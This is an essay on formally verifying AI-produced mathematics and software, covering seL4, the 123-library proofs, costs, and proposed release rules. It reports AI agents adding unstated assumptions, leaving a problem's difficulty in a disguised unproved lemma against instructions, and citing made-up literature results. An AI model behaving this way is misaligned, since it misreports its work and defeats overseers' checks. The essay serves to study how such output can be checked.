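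Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task that no program can always solve. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but it is little help in estimating how often a good one would fail on ordinary papers. The mismatches they found are more useful evidence for that. To be sure that a paper and its formal proof agree, a person has to compare them step by step, which is close to the refereeing that formalization was supposed to replace.

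Some mathematicians want more than correctness. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), says he believes results checked in Lean but regards this as an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a theorem is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. Most mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never checked, and a kernel is a more dependable authority than a tired referee. But a referee can also explain why a proof works, and if the referee's job disappears, someone else has to do that.

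Experts also have to judge things that Lean can't check, such as whether a paper gives proper credit to earlier work and whether a formal definition of a quantum field theory captures what physicists mean by one. A theorem about such theories would need expert readers no matter how reliable Lean's kernel is.

### Should people formalize everything now?

These checks establish that a theorem is true, but people who formalize mathematics disagree about whether the code has any further use. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Their main example is the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof that the AI system Gauss finished. The human team tried to clean up Gauss's code but concluded that it was better to throw it away and write the formalization properly, still with plenty of help from AI.

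Nobody seriously doubted the sphere-packing theorem or Fermat's Last Theorem, so confirming them added little. Avigad and colleagues think formalizing such theorems is worthwhile because people can then generalize them, connect them with other subjects and find better definitions. Lee, who worked on the sphere-packing project, gives a small example. Textbooks usually require every element of a group to have an inverse on both sides, but Lean's definition requires only a left inverse, because it can be proved to be a right inverse too. People tend to notice such things while doing the work, and may miss them if a machine writes millions of lines they never read.

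Avigad and colleagues also fear that a huge library nobody wants to use could waste millions of dollars and discourage people from building a better one, since funders and researchers might regard the job as done. They therefore consider a bad formalization of known results worse than none.

They make an exception for results that are in doubt. They accept that the Lean check of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof mattered, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible. Such a formal proof can be useful even if people run it once and never build on it. So their complaint about unused code applies to attempts to build a library, but much less to formal proofs used to check AI systems.

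Asher argues for speed. He expects that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that other machines will be able to build only on the part that is formal. Each new result also needs its background formalized first. The formalization of OpenAI's counterexample to Erdős's conjecture had about 33,000 lines when it assumed two results from class field theory, and 1.2 million when it was complete. If every group keeps formalizing its own background in incompatible versions, they will repeat the same work many times. Asher wants the work done once, in a public library that has a single definition of each concept and links each formal statement to its informal source.

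Hales supports the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman launched in September. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) quotes the project's aim of translating "all known math into formal code". Lichtman estimates that this would take about 10 billion lines of Lean, which is 4,000 times the size of Mathlib.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Avigad and colleagues also want nearly all of mathematics formalized, in a coordinated effort with AI doing much of the work. Asher concedes that Anthropic's Fermat code would be hard to build on, and neither side wants many separate projects like it.

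They differ mainly over how much has to be right before large-scale code generation starts. If AI systems can reorganize a badly designed library with little effort, it makes sense to generate the code now and improve it later. If they can't, every new file that depends on a poor definition makes that definition harder to change. The sphere-packing team's experience supports Avigad and colleagues here, but it concerns one project and an AI system from early 2026. Newer systems may be much better at reorganizing libraries, and a published case of AI turning a large one-off proof into a library that other people use would strongly support Asher's side.

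Asher expects AI systems to navigate the library by searching, so long or ugly proofs matter less to him as long as the statements are clear. Avigad and colleagues want mathematicians to work in the library alongside AI, so they consider readable definitions and sensible organization part of its purpose.

Both plans need people to check definitions. In the classification of finite simple groups, the crucial definitions were about 2% of the lines that the theorem's file imported. If people had to read the same share of a 10-billion-line library, they would read over 200 million lines. At a minute a line, this would take about 2,000 person-years, or 14 times Wiedijk's estimate for formalizing the whole undergraduate curriculum by hand.

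## Is the overhead similar when the thing to be proved is software?

Before AI, proving software correct took about as much extra work as formalizing mathematics. The best documented case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls everything else). The kernel took 2.2 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct, or nine times as long (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, *seL4*, 2009). Barendregt and Wiedijk's estimates for textbook mathematics give a ratio of ten. AI can now write proofs about software too, but programs rarely come with an exact statement of what they should do, so someone usually has to write one first.

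### What a proof about a program establishes

A theorem about a program needs a specification of what the program should do and a formal model of how it runs. For a C program, the model defines what each construct does to the computer's memory. The theorem states that the program meets the specification on every permitted input, whereas a test checks one input at a time.

Programmers normally test their code rather than write an informal proof that it works, so there is no informal text to divide by and no de Bruijn factor. The usual measure is the proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof divided by lines of code. It depends heavily on what the proof establishes, since it is much easier to show that a program never crashes than that it always gives the right answer.

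| Program | What the proof establishes | Size of program | Lines of proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The C code does what the specification describes | 8,700 lines | 200,000 | 23 |
| CompCert, a C compiler | Compiled programs behave like their source code | About 10,000 lines | About 100,000 | 10 |
| Typical program from the 2026 Anthropic project | No crashes or memory errors | 18,000 machine instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |

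### How people verified seL4 and CompCert

Klein's team proved seL4 correct in Isabelle by comparing three descriptions of the kernel:

1. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines describes what each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) should do, but not how.
2. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Software translated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
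3. The C code is the kernel that actually runs.

One proof shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. It has about 110,000 lines and took 8 person-years. A second proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. It has about 55,000 lines and took less than 3 person-years. The total of 200,000 lines also includes libraries and generated proofs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, leaves 1,200 lines of unverified start-up code out of its count of the C code, which raises the ratio of proof to C code from 23 to 27.

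Wiedijk's rate for mathematics, 2.5 person-years per megabyte, fits the seL4 proof well. The proof's 200,000 lines come to 6.8 MB if they average 34 bytes each, as in the Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem. At Wiedijk's rate, that would take 17 person-years, close to the actual 20. As in mathematics, much of the work was reusable. About 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a similar new kernel to take only 6. Writing and verifying that kernel would then take 8 person-years, about twice what a standard cost model predicts for building seL4 without a proof.

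Most of the work in the first proof went into invariants, facts that have to hold before and after every system call. For example, the kernel keeps some threads in a list where each item points to the next and previous ones, and the back pointers must always be right. The team had to show that every kernel operation preserves this fact, including operations that have nothing to do with the list. With more than 150 invariants, a small change to the code can affect a lot of the proof. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code, but reverification took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Another extension took much less effort for its size. It added 37% to the Haskell code and changed 12% of what was there, and verifying it took 32% of the earlier verification time.

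Maintenance matters more for software than for mathematics, because software keeps changing while a proved theorem stays the same. When the software changes, its owner has to pay for new proofs as well as new code.

Verification found 144 bugs in the C code, mainly typos, misread specifications and places where someone had forgotten to update the code. Many of them could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. Students' projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 others before the C verification began in earnest.

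CompCert has a lower ratio. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof in Rocq that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. The proof grew to about 100,000 lines and took roughly six person-years. Leroy also wrote the compiler in Rocq, which probably helped because the proof could refer directly to the compiler's code. The proof still needed formal models of C and of the machine language that CompCert produces.

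### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that they had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

The project got its specifications with little work, because the libraries already had fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz project for open-source software. A fuzz test feeds a program many generated inputs and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the project converted these tests into formal specifications automatically. Claude then proved in Rocq that nothing goes wrong for any input up to 64 MB.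 There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property as a normal exit, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V, a type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), which describes a similar project for ordinary PC processors, explains that working at this level removes the need to trust the compiler and lets one model of the processor cover programs from many languages. But the proofs are longer. If a line of C compiles to about five instructions, 33 lines of proof per instruction come to about 170 per line of C. That is seven times seL4's ratio, even though the property proved is much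 weaker than seL4's.

Among the mathematical projects, the Poincaré formalization cost about 1 cent a line, and the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem cost about 12 cents a line by the higher estimate. At those rates, 180 million lines would cost roughly $1.7 million to $21 million, or $14,000 to $170,000 a library. The real figure could be lower, because proofs about machine code repeat the same kinds of step many times and software can generate some of them.

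According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in which certain inputs made the program write outside its allocated memory.

OpenNET also reports limits to the guarantees. The formal model leaves out problems with threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading shared code when a program starts) and faulty hardware. The property is also weak, since a decompression library that always returned an empty file would satisfy it. The project needed better specifications to prove stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it matches a formal description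 of the language. To check the interpreter against the real Python, the project ran both on 1.7 million random programs and got the same result 99.95% of the time. The other 850 or so cases were known oddities.

Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging system. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the machine code of Signal's main library. The properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and an agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Reading those lines at one a minute would take about 11 working weeks and cost about $22,000 at $50 an hour.

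### Where Claude got stuck

Some much smaller proofs have gone badly. *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes an attempt in April 2026 to finish a Rocq proof about Rust, a programming language that lets one part of a program temporarily "borrow" data from another. The theorem was that two formal accounts of borrowing keep agreeing as a program runs. Claude quickly proved most of the cases, but not the one where a program moves a value out of its place in memory.

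Over four days and more than 3,000 attempts to compile the code, Claude tried four approaches. The first three kept the project's original description of memory as a structure with two holes. In the fourth, Claude described places in memory by the paths that lead to them. If two paths don't overlap, it makes no difference which place the program changes first. This was the right idea, but Claude could not connect it to the rest of the proof, and five lemmas remained unproved. A student, Aleksandr Pak, then started from Claude's new definitions, simplified the connection and finished the proof in two days. At $50 an hour, Pak's time would cost about $800, though the job would presumably have taken longer without Claude's definitions and its notes on what had failed.

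The post's author blames the cycle of compiling and fixing. An error message shows that a particular step failed, but not that the whole approach is wrong, so Claude kept trying small variations. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes the same problem in 2025. An expert at Galois, a verification company, used the coding tool Claude Code to formalize a paper on reasoning about concurrent programs. Claude sometimes completed a large task at the first attempt, and usually needed only a few rounds of correction. In rare cases, it misunderstood a concept in a way that Lean did not reject, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. These mistakes caused the longest delays, and because of them the expert thought the project had probably taken longer than it would have by hand.

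Neither post names the version of Claude. A third case, from May 2026, used Claude Opus 4.7. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* describes how a University of Washington student with little experience of proof assistants formalized a paper on how computers round numbers. Claude proved all eight theorems in nearly two working days and wrote over 5,000 lines of Lean. Most of that time went to problems in the paper's definitions. Claude had added assumptions to some theorems without saying so, and when the student asked it to remove them, it found counterexamples to the theorems as the paper stated them.

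All three cases predate the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The models have improved since, and systems such as AutoformBot avoid some of these failures by handing a stuck proof to a fresh agent. Galois itself has become more optimistic, and argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification. Giving a current model the Rust theorem as it stood before April could show how much has changed.

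### Why the specification is the harder limit

In seL4, the abstract specification took about 4 person-months, less than 2% of the time spent on the proof. If AI reduced the work of the proof by a factor of a hundred, the proof would take the equivalent of 2.4 person-months, less than the specification. The estimate of 4 person-months is also too low, because the first proof led to about 300 changes in the specification.

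Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this shift has already happened. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they stand to gain from the expert work that remains, but their examples are convincing. For a queue that several parts of a program share, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations can be interrupted, and what happens if memory runs out. A proof can't settle these questions, because the answers depend on what the program is for.

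In mathematics, a formal statement usually corresponds to an informal theorem. For software, the nearest equivalent may be a manual, some tests or an idea in the programmer's head. AI systems can draft a specification from the code, but Tolmach and Klaus report that the drafts often describe a different program. When researchers asked Claude to model how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such specifications scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. A specification drawn from the code can also turn a bug into a requirement, since the code is the only evidence of what the programmer wanted.

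Even a good specification covers only the part of the system that someone has modelled. The blog post *who watches the watchers* reports that fuzz testing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that Lean programs need in order to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified".

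### Outputs with no formal statement

Keles also points out that some software has no general definition of correctness. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can prove that a button responds to every click, but whether the screen is pleasant to use depends on taste and on who is using it.

Much of what people ask AI systems for is even further from anything a kernel could check. If an AI system forecasts a 30% chance that a river will flood next year, Lean can check that the number follows from a statistical model, but not that the model describes the river. Similarly, someone could enter a drug trial's results as axioms and derive the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure, but the proof would compile even if the clinic had recorded the measurements wrongly. Advice adds a further difficulty, because whether someone should take a job depends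 on what they want from life, which they may not know.

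## Can AI developers afford a rule that mathematical output must be formal?

A formal proof is most useful to someone who can't judge an AI system's mathematics without help, which is a reason to consider requiring one. Under such a rule, a developer could release a theorem only with a formal proof. The developer would be competitive if it did not fall far behind a rival allowed to release ordinary proofs.

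Three kinds of overhead could make it fall behind. Formal proofs cost extra money, they delay results, and some output is lost because the developer can't formalize it in time. The money part is a ratio:

money overhead = (informal cost + formalization cost) ÷ informal cost

At a ratio of 1 the formal proof adds no cost, and at 2 it doubles the cost of a result. A developer under the rule also can't release results that it fails to formalize in time. Suppose two developers have the same budget and only one is under the rule. If that developer has a money overhead of M, formalizes a share q of its results in time, and pays for the failed attempts too, it releases q/M times as many results as the other. With M = 2 and q = 0.8, it releases 40% as many.

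### The ratio in two cases

In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. A proof in November of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all of them lie on that line, has since superseded both results. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the August work took 31 million output tokens. Claude and an Anthropic staff member also produced a Lean version of the proof, but Anthropic's account doesn't give its cost or length.

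Other research papers give some idea of the length. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which describes an AI system for formalizing research papers, reports between 3,988 and 14,592 lines for results on problems posed by Paul Erdős. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used about 460 output tokens per line of finished proof in August and about 1,050 in November. Combining the low figures and then the high ones gives a range for the zeta result:

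4,000 lines × 460 tokens ≈ 1.8 million tokens, so (31 + 1.8) ÷ 31 ≈ 1.06

15,000 lines × 1,050 tokens ≈ 16 million tokens, so (31 + 16) ÷ 31 ≈ 1.5

The price of a token cancels out if both stages read about as much text for every token they write. On these assumptions, the Lean version added between 6% and 50% to the cost of the result. It could have added much more if Mathlib lacked the earlier research that Claude's proof relies on. At 200,000 lines, the ratio would be between 4 and 8.

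The other case is OpenAI's counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős's, where missing background did account for most of the code. Proving two results from class field theory increased it from about 33,000 lines to 1.2 million. The table prices each line at 1 to 12 cents, from the Poincaré project's cost to the higher estimate for Fermat. OpenAI did not publish the cost of the informal proof, so the table uses $1,000, the upper end of the rough estimate by Leech and colleagues for an average result in OpenAI's October release.

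| What the developer formalizes | Formalization cost | Money overhead |
|---|---|---|
| The paper, assuming two known results | $330–4,000 | 1.3–5 |
| Everything down to the axioms | $12,000–144,000 | 13–145 |

A famous problem may well have cost more than $1,000 to solve, which would lower every figure in the last column. The difference between the rows is more reliable, because it comes from the line counts. Some of the cost in the second row might not recur if later projects can reuse the class field theory.

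### When a formal proof saves money

According to Aarhus University, the two main kinds of AI systems for research mathematics are formal systems, which write proofs that a compiler checks, and informal systems, which write arguments that human experts have to check. The strongest systems of both kinds mostly run on the same general language models, so a developer that chooses a formal system doesn't have to build a separate model for it.

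The largest test of the formal line on open problems comes from Google DeepMind. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, describe a simple agent that works like this:

1. It receives a Lean file that states the problem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. A language model edits the file. After each edit Lean compiles it, and the model uses any error message to decide what to change next.
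3. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the agent writes a comment about what it has learned and starts another session from the current file.
4. When no gaps remain, a separate tool checks the finished file, much as comparator does.

The researchers gave their most elaborate agent two additional features. It could pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a system DeepMind had trained on olympiad-style problems, and it kept a shared pool of partial proofs. A cheaper language model ranked these proofs so that the agent could concentrate on the most promising ones.

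The team ran the elaborate agent on 353 open Erdős problems that already had formal statements. It solved nine of them, at a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

When the researchers later gave the nine solved problems to the simple agent, it solved all of them too. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but about twice as expensive on the rest. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the simple agent running on smaller language models solved any of the nine. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from the general model. But this comparison covers only problems the elaborate agent had already solved, so it doesn't show which of the other 344 the simple agent might have solved.

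A few hundred dollars is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's informal results, though the problems and models were different. The few-hundred-dollar figure also excludes failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the search would have cost about $106,000, or $11,800 per solved problem. The true cost is probably higher, because the agent kept working on unsolved problems for up to 3,000 sessions.

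Informal systems also make mistakes, and people have to find them. *LeanMarathon* cites an earlier DeepMind project in which an informal system attempted Erdős problems. Graders marked 200 of its candidate solutions and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". If an expert spent one hour on each candidate at $50 an hour, checking would have cost about $770 for each of those 13 solutions.

With formal proofs, experts can wait until Lean has accepted something. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts confirm the formal statement after each success, so they did this for nine problems and not for all 353. The saving makes a simple test possible. Formalization pays for itself if

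formalization cost + cost of checking the statement < cost of checking the informal proof.

If the statement takes an hour and the informal candidates cost $770, the developer can spend up to $720 on formalization. That pays for 6,000 lines at 12 cents each or 72,000 at 1 cent, so a result as long as the one reported in *LeanMarathon* could easily cost less with a formal proof than without one. The developer must also limit how long its system spends trying to formalize wrong candidates, since those attempts never succeed.

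*LeanMarathon* describes a complete Lean proof as closing the gap between 200 candidates and 13, but such a proof excludes only candidates with logical errors. Lean will still accept a correct answer to a question nobody meant to ask. DeepMind's own agent produced two such answers, to problems about the density of a set of numbers. It proved both for one standard definition of density, and the problems' wording then had to change to specify another. The agent later solved the corrected versions.

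Formal proof may also help an AI system find results. Anthropic says that writing Lean seems to help Claude prove new theorems, because Claude can test its hypotheses with partial formal proofs, much as it does with numerical simulations. In the zeta project, 13 of about 60 Claude subagents only looked for errors in the others' arguments, and a compiler could have done part of that job. Avigad and colleagues expect AI systems to write formal proofs as they work and drop any line of reasoning that Lean rejects. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit compiler feedback with part of their simple agent's success.

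These observations come from people who build or use such systems. A better test would give one model the same open problems with and without Lean, on the same token budget, and count the correct results.

Taylor, a mathematician who formalizes his own papers with AI, sees a similar benefit for people. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically splits into five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. He formalizes some of these parts as "checkpoints" so that he and his collaborators can take bigger risks with the rest.

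Sometimes the formal proof comes first and the ordinary proof is the extra work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI system Aristotle, starting from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro, produced a formal proof on 6 January 2026. Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and the readable paper came afterwards, as a write-up of the Lean code.

### Where the overhead is still high

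DeepMind's successes were mostly in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature. In other subjects, even stating a theorem formally can be hard. In Xena's *The Annals Challenge*, Kevin Buzzard announces that his team has formalized the statements of 50 important theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. These theorems cover about 20% of the papers the journal has published since 2020, and the team had to add many definitions to Mathlib to state them. For many of the other papers, a developer would probably have to write new definitions before its system could start on the proof.

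A formal-only rule would push developers towards subjects with good formal libraries. They could avoid most of the overhead by having their systems work on combinatorics rather than algebraic geometry. The financial overhead would then look small, but results in the neglected subjects would be lost because nobody tried to find them.

OpenAI's releases suggest that the overhead grows with the number and variety of results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that on 1 August 2026 the company published 249 pages containing ten results, each with a Lean proof. Its October release had 722 papers from 17 branches of mathematics, and the counts on Xena imply that only about 39% had Lean code for their main result. A strict rule would have held back the rest that day, even if formalization had cost nothing.

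Much of this loss is delay, since OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them. The company also did not have to finish them first, so the 39% it chose to have ready may not be the most it could have managed.

Delays range from hours, as with the Navier–Stokes proof, to about a month for the full formalization of the Erdős counterexample. A day makes little difference when experts can take months to understand a new proof. A month could matter if several companies' models are working on the same famous problem, because credit usually goes to whoever announces first. A company that adopted the rule alone would take a bigger risk than if the rule applied to every company, since they would then all face similar delays.

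The rule would also burden some developers more than others. *LeanMarathon* reports that Aristotle, the only commercial Lean agent its team could get access to, failed after tens of hours on both papers that the team's own system had formalized. Companies with the best models and agent software would thus have an advantage, though it would probably shrink. Taylor reports that formalizing a paper with AI was far from trivial in February 2026 and has become much easier since. More than a dozen mathematicians in his field have now done it.

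People still have to check the formal statements. About ten hours of Lean classes were enough for Taylor to do this confidently for his own papers, which comes to $500 at $50 an hour. That is cheap if every field has a few such people. But Taylor already knew what his theorems were supposed to mean. Somebody checking an AI system's theorem in an unfamiliar subject would need much longer, especially if the definitions were new.

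### Three possible rules

The overhead a rule creates depends on what has to be formal. The table compares three versions of the rule from the point of view of a weak checker, meaning a person or a less capable AI system that can run Lean and read a formal statement but can't judge the argument.

| Rule | What the developer has to produce | What a weak checker can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Everything formal | Formal proofs of every result and step in the paper, and of all the background | Every result in the paper and the reasoning behind it |
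| Headline theorem formal | One formal statement with a complete proof, by any route | The main theorem, but not the paper's argument or its other results |
| Formal skeleton | A formal statement of every main step, with formal proofs of only some | The main theorem follows if all the unproved steps are true |

**Requiring everything to be formal** is the only version of the rule that makes the written argument itself trustworthy. The developer has to keep the paper and the code matched, as the Flyspeck team did with its lemma codes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release would fail this requirement because its written proof and its Lean proof don't correspond. Checking also takes more work, since somebody must compare the statement of every lemma in the paper with the code.

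Requiring a formal proof of only the **headline theorem** is easier for both the AI system and the checker. The system can use whichever proof is easiest to formalize, and the checker has to read only one statement and its definitions. The Navier–Stokes release would pass, but the OpenAI paper on Lech's conjecture would fail because its Lean code proves only a corollary. This rule doesn't help much when libraries lack background material, because a complete proof of one theorem may still need all of it, as the Erdős counterexample did.

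With a formal skeleton, the developer can leave some steps as ordinary prose, marked with `sorry` in the code. The kernel confirms that the theorem follows from these steps and the formally proved ones, and people check a sample of the informal steps. In the Erdős case, leaving two known results without formal proofs would have saved 97% of the lines.

Random spot checks give little protection, because a single false step can invalidate a proof and a small sample will probably miss it. Suppose a skeleton leaves 40 steps informal and the checker examines ten at random. If four of the 40 are false, the checker has a 70% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance falls to 25%.

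AI systems also tend to leave the hardest part of a proof in the gaps that a skeleton allows. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's best failed attempts, they often found the whole difficulty of a problem in a single unproved lemma that only slightly reworded the target. The agent kept doing this even when told not to. In several other attempts, it left lemmas unproved because they were supposedly established in the literature, but the results turned out to be made up. Lean would accept the skeletons from both kinds of attempt.

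So a skeleton rule should restrict which steps can stay informal. The safest restriction is probably to allow only published theorems, each with a reference and a formal statement. A specialist can then compare every assumption with the source, which for the Erdős counterexample means two comparisons. The weak checker has to rely on that specialist and the published literature, but not on the AI system's new reasoning.

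With that restriction, a skeleton is the best of the three rules for subjects that formal libraries barely cover, and the developer can release the result at that stage and fill in the background later. Where Mathlib already has the background, the headline rule takes little extra work and needs no specialist to vouch for the assumptions. Incomplete formal proofs also helped DeepMind's mathematician collaborators, who found that they could concentrate on the unproved goals in a sketch without rechecking the rest.

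### Who has proposed requiring formal proofs

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed a more ambitious programme called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable effects on the world, and a verifier. The verifier would supply a proof, or a weaker quantitative guarantee, that an AI system meets the specification in that model. Such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model, and nobody has an exact model of a hospital or an economy. A rule limited to mathematics covers far less of what AI systems do, but it avoids this problem because a theorem about prime numbers doesn't depend on facts about the physical world.

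The most developed proposal of 2026 comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a company formalize its AI-generated proofs "as far as possible" and supply a file for the comparator tool. If formalization would take unacceptably long, the company should state how much it has formalized. The group gives as an acceptable example a proof that is formal apart from standard results, which is close to the restricted skeleton.

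This recommendation applies only to results that nobody yet understands. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group wants it to go through the usual process of preprint, peer review and talks. This exception greatly reduces the overhead, because a developer can pay a mathematician to master the argument instead of paying for a formal proof.

The group also asks companies to publish the time and estimated computing cost of each result, and how many comparable problems their models failed to solve. If companies also reported what the Lean versions cost, outsiders could calculate the financial overhead directly. OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for its October release. It reports that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, but its announcement gives no such figure for formalization.

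Anthropic expects it to become common to produce a formal proof alongside the version for human readers, but has not presented this as a rule for its own releases. One of Epoch AI's benchmarks does have a strict rule. A model gets credit for resolving an open conjecture only if comparator accepts its proof or disproof. The rule works there partly because people settled the formal statements in advance. Most came from an existing library of formalized open problems, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, reviewed those that Epoch AI had to formalize itself.

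Some specialist publications, such as Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, have long accepted only proofs that a proof assistant can check. The debate about ordinary journals has focused more on disclosure. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals and conferences should urgently require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. Disclosure takes an author almost no effort, but a referee who learns that a model wrote the proof still has to check it.

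Other mathematicians worry that formal proofs will seem more trustworthy than they are. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, warns that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments, including formalizations. It attributes the difficulty to translating between the computer's version of a concept and the human one. Under a good rule, developers would therefore have to budget for people to check statements, as Epoch AI did.

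Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object more fundamentally. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued against proving programs correct, on the grounds that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read it, criticize it, generalize it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. They name three flaws in automated proof. Someone has to decide what to prove (specification), someone has to check the checker (regress), and a proof that nobody understands may be of no use to mathematics (utility). They think human attention is the scarce resource, and that a flood of unread papers will use it up.

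Developers and checkers can reduce but not eliminate the problems raised by the first two objections by reading statements carefully and running several kernels. The third objection is strongest if the purpose of a proof is to teach people something. It is weaker when a developer just needs to know whether its AI system's claim is true, for instance because the next step of a calculation depends on it.

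A formal-only rule might appeal even to DeMillo and Lipton because it would save readers' attention. In October it would have held back more than half of OpenAI's papers, and readers would not have had to look for logical errors in the rest. But the rule would not pay for anyone to understand the remaining papers. The advisory group wants AI companies to fund that work separately, through independent nonprofit institutions, in proportion to the importance and complexity of what they release.
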